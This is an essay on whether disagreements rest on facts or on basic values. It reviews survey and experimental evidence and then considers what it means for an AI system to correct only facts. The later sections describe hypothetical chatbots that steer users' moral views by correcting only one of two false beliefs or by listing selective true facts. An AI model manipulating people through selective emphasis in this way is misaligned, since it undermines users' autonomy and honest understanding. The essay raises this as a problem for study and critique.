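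The researchers also ask a question closer to Sen's. Respondents say which advantages and disadvantages they think a policy has, and whether they would change their position if they knew for certain that one of these was real or was not. The answers could show whether Republicans and Democrats who disagree about a policy think their positions depend on the same facts. In *Political Polarization*, Noray, Noray and Zhu (2026) registered a follow-up with 2,000 people that focuses on the value each respondent considers most important. According to the registry, both trials run until the end of 2026. Neither entry contains results, so the trials do not yet show how much disagreement would remain if people agreed on the facts.

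Even if the parties agreed with the same value statements, that would not show that Friedman was right. Suppose 90% of each party agree that society should reward effort, and 90% agree that it should protect people from poverty. The parties don't differ on either statement, but they may still disagree about which matters more when a policy forces a choice between them. Asking people for their most important value would reveal some of these differences, but not how much of that value they would give up for another.

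A researcher could instead compare people with the same factual beliefs. In an imaginary survey, 70% of one party and 30% of another support capital punishment, a gap of 40 percentage points. The gap is 25 points among respondents who are equally confident that capital punishment deters crime. It falls to 18 among those who also agree about how often courts convict innocent people, and to 17 among those who agree about costs too. Differences in values may not account for all of the remaining 17 points, because some could come from a belief that nobody asked about, such as whether prisons can hold dangerous murderers.

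Comparing people in this way can also make values look less important than they are. *Motivated political reasoning* (Barron, Becker and Huck, 2025) reports an experiment with more than 1,800 Americans in which thinking about their values changed people's factual beliefs. If some of the imaginary respondents believe in deterrence because they already think murderers deserve to die, part of the 23 points that disappeared was due to values as well. Correcting their beliefs would then change fewer votes than the comparison suggests. To find out how many, the researcher would have to change people's beliefs and measure how their opinions change.

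### The same evidence and different conclusions

People who agree on the facts can be hard to find. In a Pew Research Center survey (2025), 83% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans, including those who lean towards each party, said that the two parties' voters disagree on basic facts. These figures measure what people believe about voters, and may exaggerate how much the voters disagree.

Giving people the same information does not always bring their factual beliefs closer together. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) presents a model in which everyone updates by Bayes' rule, yet a single piece of public evidence drives their beliefs further apart. This can happen when the evidence bears on several questions at once. Suppose two men each have a credence of 0.5 that executions deter crime, and an institute announces that they don't. The first man trusts the institute and thinks the announcement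 is four times as likely if executions don't deter crime as if they do, so his credence falls to 0.2. The second thinks the institute usually reports the opposite of what it finds. He considers the announcement four times as likely if executions do deter crime, so his credence rises to 0.8. If the two men agreed about the death penalty before, they might now disagree, although they have the same values and heard the same announcement.

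An observer who knew only that both men had read and understood the report might conclude that they disagreed about values. To compare their values, she would have to ask what they now believed about deterrence, not just what evidence they had seen.

Two people may also accept the same facts without giving them the same attention. Brandt considered the theory that a moral judgment is mistaken if the person would not make it when impartial and vividly informed of all the relevant facts. A man who has watched a bird die on a string and a man who has only been told that birds feel pain may both say that the bird suffers. If the second man changed his moral judgment after watching, it would be misleading to say that their basic values had differed. Likewise, a landlord and a tenant might agree about every effect of rent control but disagree about whether to have it because each prefers the policy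 that benefits him.

Brandt described a disagreement that would be harder to explain in these ways. Some people regard equality of welfare as a basic human right, while others are indifferent to it. He supposed that both groups have exactly the same beliefs about what it is and what it would lead to. If their views did not simply follow their social class, we might conclude that both groups were already impartial and that more information would probably not change their minds. On the theory he was considering, neither group would then be mistaken, so there might be no way to settle the dispute. But this conclusion assumes that the only reasonable way to correct people's moral judgments is to show them what they would think if they were informed and impartial. Someone indifferent to equality might also find that his indifference conflicts with his other value judgments.

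## Do people know which of their value judgments are basic?

In everyday arguments, people seldom compare all their factual beliefs before deciding that they disagree about values. They rely on what each person says about their own opinion. Suppose one woman says that nothing could make her accept executions, and her neighbour says that he supports them only because they deter murderers. Their friends will probably stop sending her studies of deterrence and send them to him instead. But some fact might change her judgment, and he might still support executions after learning that they deter nobody. Sen pointed out that asking people is inconclusive, and psychologists and pollsters have since collected evidence about both kinds of mistake.

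### Values that people refuse to trade off

A protected value is one that a person says may not be traded off against any benefit. The psychologists Baron and Spranca proposed in *Protected Values* (1997) that such values express absolute rules about actions rather than about consequences. Protected values are a problem for economists who survey people about how much a forest is worth to them, because a single infinite answer makes the average infinite.

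A protected value can be a non-basic judgment, because a person who would not give it up for any benefit may still be relying on some other factual belief, such as that courts make mistakes. But anyone who says "no matter how great the benefits" is claiming that a large class of facts could not affect their judgment, and an experimenter can test this claim.

In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Baron and Leshner first interviewed 50 students in Philadelphia about thirteen actions, such as cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest or electing a politician who has made racist comments. For each action, the students said whether it was never acceptable, however great the benefits, or acceptable if the benefits were great enough. On average, 57% of the answers were "never". The figure ranged from 28% for eating tuna when the fishing boats kill dolphins to 90%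 for a company dumping its trash in a river.

Leshner then told the students that some of these answers might not reflect protected values, and asked them to think of benefits that would make each action acceptable. They found one for 53% of their protected answers, but in those cases they withdrew the original answer only 23% of the time, or 10% of all the protected answers. A student who suggests that a cure for malaria would justify felling a forest, and then repeats that no benefit would, seems to contradict herself, but she may have meant only that somebody else would accept the trade.

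Perhaps the students would have qualified their absolute rule if given the chance. In a second experiment, Baron and Leshner offered 50 people on the internet a list of more careful answers. Even so, participants chose "I cannot imagine any situations in which this is acceptable" in 38% of cases. In 28% of cases, they said that the action was unacceptable as a general rule but that the rule should have exceptions. They said in only 7% of cases that they could imagine situations with sufficient benefits but that these never occur in the real world.

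The best evidence that reflection changes these answers comes from the fourth experiment, which had 63 participants and eight items. Some participants tried to think of benefits that would justify four of the eight actions, then answered the original questions again. The share of protected answers fell from 48% to 34% for those four actions and hardly changed, from 46% to 47%, for the others. The other four actions serve as a control, because people often change their answers when they see a question twice. In the third experiment, the protected answers that Baron and Leshner challenged became less common, but participants also became more absolute about some unchallenged actions, and the overall share fell only from 57% to 54%.

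In the fourth experiment, participants tried to think of a justifying benefit for 51 actions that they had called unacceptable whatever the benefits. They gave up the absolute answer in 17 cases. In 16 they thought of a benefit but kept their answer, and in 18 they could not think of one. Baron and Leshner describe protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held", which fits the 17 cases better than the other 34. A longer conversation might have changed more answers. But some participants may have changed their answers to be helpful, since being asked to find a justification suggested which answer the experimenter hoped for.

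Perhaps no one in these experiments changed a value judgment because of a fact. A woman who remembers that a rainforest might contain a cure for cancer has noticed a case that her rule covered and decided that the rule was too strict. Her general judgment changed through reflection, without her learning anything new about rainforests. Her answer does suggest that her judgment about a particular forest is non-basic, since she thinks it would be wrong to cut that forest down but would think otherwise if she came to believe that a cure depended on it. The experiment shows much less about the people who could think of no benefit, because a more imaginative interviewer might have found one.

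Two absolute prohibitions can also conflict. In the fifth experiment, 52 people imagined that they were the President of the United States and had to choose between cuts to programmes such as famine relief and the protection of endangered species. Even when participants had protected values for both programmes, in 66% of cases they did not regard cutting either as morally wrong. Baron and Leshner defined protected values broadly here, counting people who opposed a cut only because it might lead to worse ones. When both values were protected, participants were also more likely to say that such choices can always be avoided (23% of cases, compared with 12%). Someone who believes that her principles never conflict has not had to decide which she would give up.

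The sixth experiment varied the risk. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to act as officials who could approve a new kind of genetically engineered wheat. In one case, the wheat would halve child malnutrition in the world's poorest countries but might kill one in every million people who ate it. Participants rated their willingness to approve the wheat at different probabilities of benefit and harm, then said whether it could be acceptable if there was any chance of the harm. Where they said it could not, they had still approved the wheat in 43% of cases when the benefit was certain and the probability of harm was one in ten million, compared with about 8% when the probability of harm was one in ten.

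Despite this result, their opposition to the harm may still have been strong. Someone who rejects options that carry too high a risk of a forbidden outcome, as in Barrington's theory, would still accept a tiny risk. Baron and Leshner suggest that people may treat very small probabilities as zero. But the participants had said that the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm, and they had not been applying that rule. In a seventh experiment, with 52 people, the number of harmful events also mattered, although people with protected values commonly say that it doesn't.

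Baron adds in *Value Analysis of Political Behavior* that people often hold values of this kind alongside others that rest on false beliefs, and that reflection can weaken them. If he is right, an opponent may do better to look for the false belief than to offer ever larger benefits.

### Absolute opposition to genetically modified food

Most of these participants were students, and they answered questions about many subjects they may never have considered. Scott et al. (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, studied one public controversy in a larger sample. In the summer of 2013 they surveyed Americans who matched the population in age, gender and income, and kept the 859 who passed two attention checks. Respondents said whether they opposed genetically engineering plants and animals, and whether it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor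 the risks". Scott et al. then excluded 56 people who gave inconsistent answers. Of the remaining 803, 515 (64%) were opponents. Of these opponents, 366 agreed that it should be prohibited whatever the benefits and risks, which is 71% of the opponents and 46% of the 803.

The same team found even higher proportions in Europe. For *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin surveyed 1,599 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France and Germany. Among opponents, 93.1% in France and 87.4% in Germany said that risks and benefits made no difference to their view.

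Scott et al. conclude that many opponents of genetically modified food will not be influenced by arguments about risks and benefits, but the survey shows only that many opponents believe this about themselves, or at least say so. Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, argue that we should not take their word for it, because people are bad at predicting how they would react in situations very different from the present. These opponents also tended to think that genetically modified food was harmful and had few benefits, so to answer the question they had to imagine a world they considered impossible. Gray and Schein compare it to asking whether child prostitution should be illegal however great its benefits. Most people would say yes, and their reason would be the harm to children.

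A confident answer to a hypothetical question can be misleading. A person who agrees that something should be banned "no matter how minor the risks" may still be picturing large risks when she answers. The same difficulty can arise when AI developers ask people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, consider this better than asking only for people's preferences, but warn that existing beliefs can distort the answers.

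Gray and Schein also reanalysed the survey data. Among the 366 absolutists, those who thought genetically modified food was riskier wanted stricter legal restrictions on it. This association was slightly stronger among the absolutists (regression coefficient 0.56) than among the other respondents (0.41). Gray and Schein conclude that the absolutism is "empty", because people who really ignored harm would not show this pattern.

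However, the association could also arise because opposition makes people think that the food is dangerous. Scott et al. had already warned that people rely on their feelings when they judge risks, especially if they know little about the subject. A man who finds modified tomatoes revolting may want them banned and may also overestimate how toxic they are. If so, convincing him that they are safe would not change his view of the ban. The reanalysis therefore gives a reason to doubt the absolutists' description of themselves, but does not show that it is false. Scott and her colleagues rejected the criticism in *Gray & Schein's (2016) Objections Are Theoretically and Statistically Faulty* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2016).

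An experiment could separate these explanations by changing what people believe about the food. Scott et al. came closest to this in a pilot study with 355 online workers. Some of them rated ten arguments for genetically modified food, including that it could prevent blindness and help to end hunger, before answering the questions about absolutism. The others answered the questions first. Absolute opposition was 29% among those who had read the arguments and 35% among those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

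Scott et al. see some conflict with Baron and Leshner, but the pilot study was too small to establish one. With roughly 170 people in each group, its result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 16 percentage points to a small rise, a range that includes the 14-point fall in Baron and Leshner's fourth experiment. The tasks also differed, because Baron and Leshner's participants thought of their own benefits, while the online workers read other people's arguments and could reject them. The absolute opponents rated even the most persuasive arguments below the middle of the scale, so many of them had probably not accepted the facts whose effect the study was meant to test.

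Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, challenged a different part of the original study. Scott et al. had found that absolutists were more easily disgusted than other people, and suggested that disgust helps to explain their opposition. Royzman and his colleagues suspected that respondents use "disgusting" for almost anything they dislike. They gave 130 students at the University of Pennsylvania two questionnaires, three weeks apart, about seven unpleasant events, such as seeing a cockroach run across the floor. In one, the students rated how disgusting each event was. In the other, they rated specific reactions, such as nausea, gagging and feeling "creeped out". Three weeks after the second questionnaire, they said how far they agreed with absolute restrictions on genetically modified food, nuclear power and stem cell research.

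Ratings of disgust correlated at 0.25 with absolute opposition to genetically modified food, which confirmed the earlier finding. But ratings of nausea, gagging and loss of appetite correlated with opposition at only 0.03, while ratings of feeling creeped out again correlated at 0.25. Royzman and colleagues conclude that the opposition comes from a fear of uncertain threats rather than from disgust. They and the original team continued to argue about how to measure disgust. In *Measurement is the core disgust problem*, Cusimano, Royzman and colleagues (2018) maintain that people who think about genetically modified food mostly feel worry and suspicion.

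This dispute is about where absolute opposition comes from, and neither side shows that the opposition is insincere. The answer would affect which facts are worth discussing. Someone worried about an unknown danger might be reassured by learning how genetic engineering works, even if she says no facts about risk could change her mind. Royzman and colleagues recommend trying this but did not test it. A correlation of 0.25 also leaves most of the variation in people's opposition unexplained.

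Opposition that really is independent of risks and benefits need not be basic. Scott et al. suspect that some conservatives object to genetic engineering because they regard nature as God's creation. Such an opponent could be right that no study of nutrition or toxicity would change his mind, yet change it if he stopped believing in God. Inbar, Scott and Rozin reported in a 2019 talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, that this opposition responds specifically to arguments that answer the moral objections. If an opponent is persuaded by an argument about whether "playing God" is wrong, she may have changed a basic judgment without revising any factual belief.

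### What if executions deterred nobody?

A person makes the opposite mistake if he says his judgment depends on a fact but would keep the judgment after learning he was wrong about the fact. Deterrence is a natural test case because it is a respectable reason for supporting capital punishment, and someone who mainly wants revenge may prefer to mention it.

Ellsworth and Ross surveyed 500 people in Northern California for *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment* (1983), and 58.8% of them supported the death penalty. Respondents generally knew little about the relevant facts. When asked what they would think if their beliefs about deterrence were wrong, they tended to say their attitude would stay the same. Yet when they gave their reasons, both supporters and opponents tended to endorse every reason on their own side. Ellsworth and Ross inferred that people's attitudes to the death penalty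 come less from reasoned beliefs than from an emotional sense of where they stand.

These respondents may have understood their own views. Many of them endorsed a factual reason but, when asked, admitted that they would hold the same view without it. The person most likely to be misled is a critic who hears only the reason. She may refute the claim that executions deter murderers and find that her opponent gives up the claim but keeps his opinion.

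National polls show that deterrence matters more to some supporters of the death penalty than to others. Gallup has asked Americans in the same words since 1953 whether they favour the death penalty for a person convicted of murder. *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* reports that 76% did in 1991. The pollsters then asked these supporters to suppose that new evidence showed the penalty did not lower the murder rate. Support fell to 52% of the whole sample, so nearly a third of the supporters no longer said that they were in favour. The poll shows both that belief in deterrence is an important source of support and that most supporters do not need it.

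But a supporter who would keep his view without deterrence may still rely on it in part, like the man who changed his mind only when he lost his beliefs about both deterrence and cost. In another 1991 result, support fell from 76% to 53% when the alternative was life imprisonment without parole. The people who changed their answers may have been the same ones who changed them on the deterrence question, or almost entirely different people. If they were the same, about a quarter of Americans supported the penalty conditionally, and if they were different, nearly half did. We can't tell from the totals which is true, or how many would have changed their minds only if they had believed both that executions deter nobody and that murderers would never be released.

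A pollster could learn more by asking each supporter about both suppositions, first separately and then together. The answers would still be predictions, and a supporter who says he wouldn't change his mind might be reluctant to admit to a stranger that his view depends on something he knows little about.

### Moral dumbfounding

In an unpublished manuscript from 2000, the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy described interviews in which they tried to remove people's factual reasons for their moral judgments. In their best-known story, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, decide to have sex once while travelling together. They enjoy it, use contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people say this was wrong and mention possible harms, such as a child with birth defects. The interviewer then reminds them that the story rules these out. Some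 people run out of reasons but still insist that it was wrong. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding.

As Scott et al. note, people hold on to judgments like this even when the experimenter explicitly eliminates the harmful consequences. This is evidence that the harms they mentioned were never their real reasons, and that their condemnation of incest is basic, only if they believe the story. In 2015, Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman reported that many participants did not believe it. These participants accepted that the story's author said no harm had occurred, but doubted that sex between siblings could leave their relationship undamaged. Once Royzman and his coauthors took these doubts into account, they found few people who condemned the act without a reason.

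Suppose a woman thinks that sex between siblings is acceptable only if the chance of serious harm is below 1%. The story of Julie and Mark persuades her to lower her estimate of that chance from 60% to 10%. She still condemns the act because of a factual belief, although the interviewer thinks he has removed it. She may also be judging Julie and Mark's decision rather than its result. A driver who races through a village without hitting anyone has still done something wrong, because he could not have known that the road would be empty.

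The Irish psychologist Cillian McHugh and his colleagues later produced dumbfounding in new samples, but how often it occurred depended on what they counted. Some people admit that they have no reasons, while others say only that "it's just wrong", which might be a refusal to answer or might state a principle. If a person holds as a basic principle that siblings should not have sex, she has no further reason to give and isn't confused. We should expect people to run out of reasons when they reach a basic judgment, but also when they rely on a factual belief that they cannot put into words, so we cannot tell from dumbfounding alone which kind of judgment someone has.

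### Correcting people's beliefs

Researchers can avoid both hypothetical questions and unbelievable stories by giving people accurate information. They randomly assign people to receive it or not, check whether it changed their beliefs, and compare the attitudes of the two groups. This is the most direct way to test whether an attitude depends on a particular belief.

In *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (2019), the political scientists Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin tested whether correcting Americans' beliefs about how many immigrants live in the United States changes their attitudes to immigration. Americans tend to overestimate the number. In seven survey experiments over eleven years, giving people the correct figure did little to change their attitudes, even when it reduced their estimates. Hopkins and his colleagues suggest that exaggerated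 estimates may be a consequence of hostility to immigrants rather than a cause of it.

If a man says there are too many immigrants, accepts that there are half as many as he thought, and still says there are too many, his judgment probably did not depend on his estimate, but this does not show that it is basic. He might give it up if he learned that immigrants do not lower his wages, or that their children learn English. The average attitude in a group could also stay almost the same because some people became more favourable and others less so, or because a few changed a great deal and many did not change at all.

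Correcting factual beliefs sometimes changes people's opinions about policy. In 2001, the political scientist Martin Gilens reported experiments in which he gave some Americans specific facts about public policy. Those who learned that the crime rate had been falling were less likely to want more spending on prisons, and those who learned how little of the federal budget goes to foreign aid were less likely to want that aid cut.

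The difference between these results may depend less on how deeply people hold the values than on how closely the fact bears on the question. Someone who wants the government to cut foreign aid is comparing what it spends with what she thinks it should spend. If she believes it spends a fifth of its budget on aid and wants it to spend a twentieth, learning that the true figure is below a hundredth gives her a reason to want an increase, even though her view of the right amount has not changed. The number of immigrants has no such direct connection with whether immigration is good for the country, since a person could think immigration is good or bad at almost any level.

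These experiments have an advantage over polls because people actually change their minds in them. But if a correction leaves opinions unchanged, other facts that the researchers did not test might still change them. When opinions do change, the experiment can show that the information changed some people's answers, but not whose, because it normally compares groups. It also does not show that the information gave them a reason to change their answers, since they may have guessed that the researcher wanted them to become more generous, or felt embarrassed by their mistake.

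### Choice blindness

Asking people why they changed their minds, or why they didn't, may not solve this last problem. An experiment published in 2012 by Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg suggests that the answers may be unreliable. They asked people in Sweden to rate on a paper questionnaire how far they agreed with statements, some about general moral principles and others about current controversies. The researchers then used a concealed strip of paper to replace two of the statements with their opposites while leaving the ratings unchanged, so that a person who had agreed with a statement now appeared to have agreed with its opposite. When the participants explained their answers aloud, 69% failed to notice at least one of the two changes. Many argued fluently for the opposite of the view they had given a few minutes earlier.

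This is called choice blindness. The arguments these participants produced later cannot have led them to their original ratings, since those arguments supported the other side. So if a man says he favours the death penalty because it deters murderers, he may have made up that reason on the spot to fit an answer he believes he has given. This could explain the respondents in California who endorsed every reason on their own side.

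The results are consistent with people having some stable value judgments. Nearly a third of the participants noticed both changes, and some of the others may have had no settled opinion on the statements. A person who has campaigned against executions for twenty years would presumably notice if her answers had been changed to support them. The experiment casts more doubt on surveys about subjects people rarely think about, which include many of the surveys of protected values.

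Strandberg and others later found that when people accepted a false record of their own political answers, their attitudes could shift towards it, and that the shift was still detectable a week later. A false factual belief about what they had said had changed their value judgments. If any value judgment that changes because of a factual belief is non-basic, their original judgments were non-basic. But few of them would have said that they now favoured a policy because they had ticked a box next to it. The false belief caused the change without giving them a reason for it, and they could not tell that this had happened.

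## What can it mean for an AI system to correct only facts?

People often do not know which of their value judgments depend on facts, so when an AI system corrects one of their factual beliefs, nobody can be sure what else will change. Its developer may still want to assure them that it only corrects facts and leaves their values to them. That assurance can make at least four different claims:

1. The system asserts only factual sentences.
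2. The system directly changes only factual beliefs.
3. The system leaves the person's basic value judgments alone.
4. The system leaves all the person's value judgments alone.

The word "directly" is needed because a system that changed only factual beliefs would leave every value judgment unchanged. The word allows value judgments to change, but only because of the new beliefs. In the model with credences, the system may change a person's credences but not the values they assign within each state.

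Suppose the woman who supports capital punishment for its deterrent effect asks a chatbot how many murders the penalty prevents, and it accurately answers that nobody knows. *Deterrence and the Death Penalty*, a 2012 report by a committee of the US National Research Council, concluded that existing studies do not show whether the penalty lowers the murder rate, raises it or has no effect. The woman, who had been certain that it deters murder, decides that the state should not kill people based on a guess and stops supporting it. The chatbot has changed one of her value judgments without saying anything about right and wrong.

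A system therefore changes value judgments whenever it corrects a factual belief and someone gives up a non-basic judgment as a result. Sen thought that hardly anyone has only basic judgments, so a system that corrects many people's beliefs will almost certainly change some of their values. A developer could prevent this only by stopping the system from correcting any belief that someone's values depend on, which would rule out most of the corrections worth making.

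The promise to leave basic judgments alone looks easier to keep. Sen defines a basic judgment as one that no change in factual belief could make a person revise, so a system that affects people only through their factual beliefs cannot make them revise one. But if Sen is right that nobody can demonstrate that a judgment is basic, nobody can prove by checking people's judgments that the developer has kept the promise or broken it. If the woman's neighbour talks to the chatbot and then stops believing that murderers deserve to die, the developer can say that the neighbour's judgment must have been non-basic. To find out whether the developer is justified in saying this, one would have to know whether the chatbot affected the neighbour only through his factual beliefs.

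Even that would not be enough if only revisions made for a reason count, because a true statement can weaken a judgment without giving a reason against it. For example, the man's opposition to executions weakened when he learned that a colleague he detested also opposed them.

### Are non-basic judgments real values?

A developer might reply that the woman valued having fewer murders and supported executions only because she thought they would achieve that. On this view, her support for executions was never one of her real values, so the chatbot removed a mistake and left her values as they were.

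This is partly right, because if she still wants fewer murders, the correction helps her pursue what she cares about. But if only basic judgments are real values, nobody can show that any particular judgment is one of a person's real values, and some people may have none. De Font-Reaulx, who explains many human values as means to more basic ones, still counts the means as values.

People may also care about a non-basic judgment in its own right. Suppose the woman has campaigned for the death penalty for twenty years, lost friends over it and promised the parents of a murdered child that she would never give up. Her support may have begun as a conclusion about murder rates, but by now it is part of how she sees herself. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research suggesting that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference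 was weak. A person can therefore become attached to a judgment for reasons unrelated to why they first made it.

This doesn't mean the chatbot should have kept quiet. The woman might be sorry to lose her old view, but even more upset to discover that a chatbot had withheld the evidence to protect it. But the developer should not tell her that nothing she valued has changed. It would be more honest to say that the system may change people's opinions by correcting their factual beliefs.

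De Font-Reaulx describes a man who values smoking only because he believes it hardly affects his health, and asks whether an AI should help him get what he wants or what he would want if he knew the risks. A chatbot can often avoid this choice by telling him the risks and letting him decide, but this is harder for a program that orders his groceries while he is at work. If the program leaves cigarettes off the list because he would not want them if he were better informed, it has acted on a prediction about his values without correcting any belief.

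### Choosing which facts to state

A system that makes only true statements of fact can still steer a person by choosing which facts to state. Suppose a man gives the death penalty 2 points because he thinks murderers deserve it. He adds 3 because he is certain that it deters murderers, and subtracts 4 because he is certain that a third of the people executed are innocent. His total is +1, so he supports the penalty.

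Suppose that both of his factual beliefs are false. If a chatbot corrects only the one about deterrence, his total falls to −2 and he opposes the penalty. If it corrects both, his total is +2 and he supports the penalty slightly more firmly than at first. In the first case, the chatbot told him nothing false and influenced him only through his factual beliefs, yet it moved him to a position he would reject if he knew both facts. A developer could do the same to millions of people by having its system check one side's claims more often than the other's, without the system ever expressing a value judgment.

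True statements can also create false beliefs. Samuel Gross and his colleagues estimated in 2014 that at least 4% of the people sentenced to death in the United States are innocent. If a chatbot describes ten exonerations in detail without mentioning any such estimate, its reader may conclude that the share is far higher.

In both cases, the system affects people through what they believe about the world. It could also change their values more directly. For example, a juror might already know that a murder was slow and painful, but want the murderer to die only after a chatbot gives her an accurate account of the victim's last hour. An accurate account of how a prisoner behaves while waiting for his execution might have had the opposite effect. Either account might barely change her estimate of any probability, yet make her care more about one consideration than she did before. So a system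 that asserts only facts may still directly change people's values.

The juror might say that she now understands something she had known only in words. On the theory about vivid information that Brandt considered, the chatbot may have improved her judgment. But to do so, it would have had to give her both accounts, since being vividly aware of only half the facts would bias her.

Any system has to choose which facts to present, because the number of true statements about capital punishment is endless. The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal similarly thought that disinterested social science was impossible because values direct researchers' attention. Mongin, in *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics* (2006), replies that an economist can study income inequality in France without feeling that it is good or bad. He seems right that choosing a topic is different from evaluating it.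 But one person's choice of facts can change another's value judgment even if the person choosing makes none.

A reasonable standard would be for the system to find the facts most likely to change the user's mind, in either direction, and state all of them. For the man with two false beliefs, it would correct both. To do this, the system has to know what the user's view depends on. It can ask him before it corrects him, but his answer may be wrong.

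Kazeev and Phan would require every AI system to be factually accurate and honest, whatever users prefer, but would let systems differ in how they weigh legitimate values. They count strategic omission to win approval as dishonest. Where candour might harm someone, they forbid fabrication but allow the system as much freedom in framing, emphasis and order as an honest doctor has. A doctor may describe the treatment before the survival rate out of kindness. But the same freedom would let a chatbot choose which of the man's two mistakes to mention first, and he might end the conversation before it mentioned the second.

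### Words that describe and evaluate

A sentence can also contain an evaluation while appearing only to describe something. Mongin imagines asking economists which of three statements are value judgments. He expects nearly all to include "The more equal the income distribution, the more just it is". He expects most to exclude a comparison of inequality in income and wealth by the Gini coefficient, a standard statistical measure. But he thinks they would disagree with each other about whether it is a value judgment to say that people with less than $5 a day live in poverty.

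Anybody can check a person's income, but the word "poverty" also implies that the person's condition is bad. Mongin imagines one economist who says that people are not poor if they have enough to eat and access to basic education and health care. Another replies that they are poor if they can afford nothing more. The economists may agree about every detail of how these people live. According to Mongin, the economists disagree about how bad it is to have only the necessities, and they will not settle who is poor until they discuss that.

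Suppose a user writes that nobody in her country is poor any more, and a chatbot tells her she is wrong because a tenth of the population lives on less than $5 a day. The World Bank currently sets its poverty line at $3 a day for extreme poverty and $8.30 for upper-middle-income countries, so someone living on $5 a day is poor by one standard and not by the other. The chatbot would be making a factual correction if it reported how many people fall below each line. If it tells her only that she is wrong, it has made a judgment about how much a person needs.

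An AI system could use only the descriptive part of a word like "cruel" if that part could be separated from the evaluative part. Hare defended this kind of analysis. Putnam, who thinks that the two parts are entangled, objected that nobody can state the descriptive part without using the word itself or a synonym. "Causing great suffering" is not equivalent to "cruel", because before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain without being cruel, and somebody can be cruel to a person who feels no pain, for example by luring a gifted young man into a life that wastes his talent. To apply the word to a new case, one has to understand what people find objectionable in the old ones.

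This argument does not imply that every sentence is evaluative. Mongin's examples of purely descriptive measures include tons of cement and income tax rates, and murder rates seem purely descriptive too. A system can also often avoid a thick term. Instead of calling an execution cruel, it can say that the prisoner remained conscious for ten minutes.

But a chatbot cannot always avoid a term like "cruel" and still correct the user. The US Constitution forbids "cruel and unusual punishments", so somebody might ask a chatbot to confirm that lethal injection is not cruel. The chatbot can describe the procedure and report what the courts have decided. If it also says that the user's opinion is false, it has evaluated the punishment as well as described it.

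A system can also report other people's evaluations without making any of its own. Mongin compares economists who do this to an actor playing Hamlet, who speaks Hamlet's lines without making his judgments. "The European Union considers the death penalty cruel" is a statement about the European Union, so a chatbot restricted to factual sentences could assert it. The chatbot could also list every government that condemns the penalty and leave out those that defend it.

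### Rules about what a system says

Published company and government rules mostly concern what a system says and what its developer intends, and contain few commitments about what will happen to users' values. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* presented the first draft of a document describing how the company wants its models, including those behind ChatGPT, to behave. Under the draft, models were to assume an objective point of view and not try to change anyone's mind. Taken literally, this would forbid factual correction, which aims to change a belief, but the draft did expect models to present facts. In one example, a user insists that the earth is flat, and the model states the scientific consensus and then declines to argue.

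OpenAI later adopted a less sweeping rule. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* says that OpenAI aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. It also treats selective emphasis and the concealment of relevant facts as possible forms of steering. This would cover a chatbot that corrected only one of the man's two mistakes in order to turn him against the death penalty. A chatbot that had no agenda but overlooked the second mistake would have the same effect on him.

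Even truthfulness is a default in this system. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users and developers can override truthfulness and objectivity, but only by explicit instruction, so that any change of factual stance is visible. A student preparing for a debate can ask for a one-sided case for executions. The article also says that intelligence alone does not determine how to weigh ethical considerations against each other. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it breaks the rules if it begins by asking the user to justify the company ethically. This keeps the model's moral opinions out of the conversation, but OpenAI still had to decide that a good answer leaves them out, and it describes such decisions as value-laden.

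OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August 2026 update that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The question "Since executions prevent murders, why did Britain abolish them?" contains such a premise, and a model that challenges it may change the user's opinion of the death penalty. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a page that tracks OpenAI's announcements, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October around five values, including honesty and transparency, and human agency. Neither change is a promise that users' value judgments will stay the same.

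Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, goes further on selection and wording. It forbids Claude to create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing, so it would rule out the misleading list of exonerations. Under the constitution, Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and generally not volunteer its own opinion. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so even if this is unwelcome.

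The constitution also restricts how Claude may influence people, and this restriction comes closer than the other rules to requiring that a system directly change only factual beliefs. Claude should not bypass a person's capacity to reason, but it may give arguments, including moral ones, and appeal to emotions when the appeal is accurate and relevant. An argument that all human beings have a right to life could change a man's mind about executions without changing his beliefs about their effects. The constitution therefore does not limit Claude to correcting facts or guarantee that a conversation will leave a person's basic judgments unchanged.

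In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets out two principles for the language models that US federal agencies buy. Models must be truthful when users ask for factual information or analysis, and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be ideologically neutral, which means developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and to obtain documentation from the companies that supply the models.

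These principles require factual answers to be true and restrict one source of value judgments. They do not limit a model to factual statements, since a user may ask for an ideological judgment, and they do not address whether users' values may change. The order's examples of bias also mix facts and values. One is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, such as popes and Vikings, in images, which is a factual error. Another is a model's answer that a user should not "misgender" somebody even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, which is a value judgment. The order also calls diversity, equity and inclusion an ideological dogma. People who accept those ideas would say that this description is itself ideological, so an agency cannot decide what is neutral just by checking facts.

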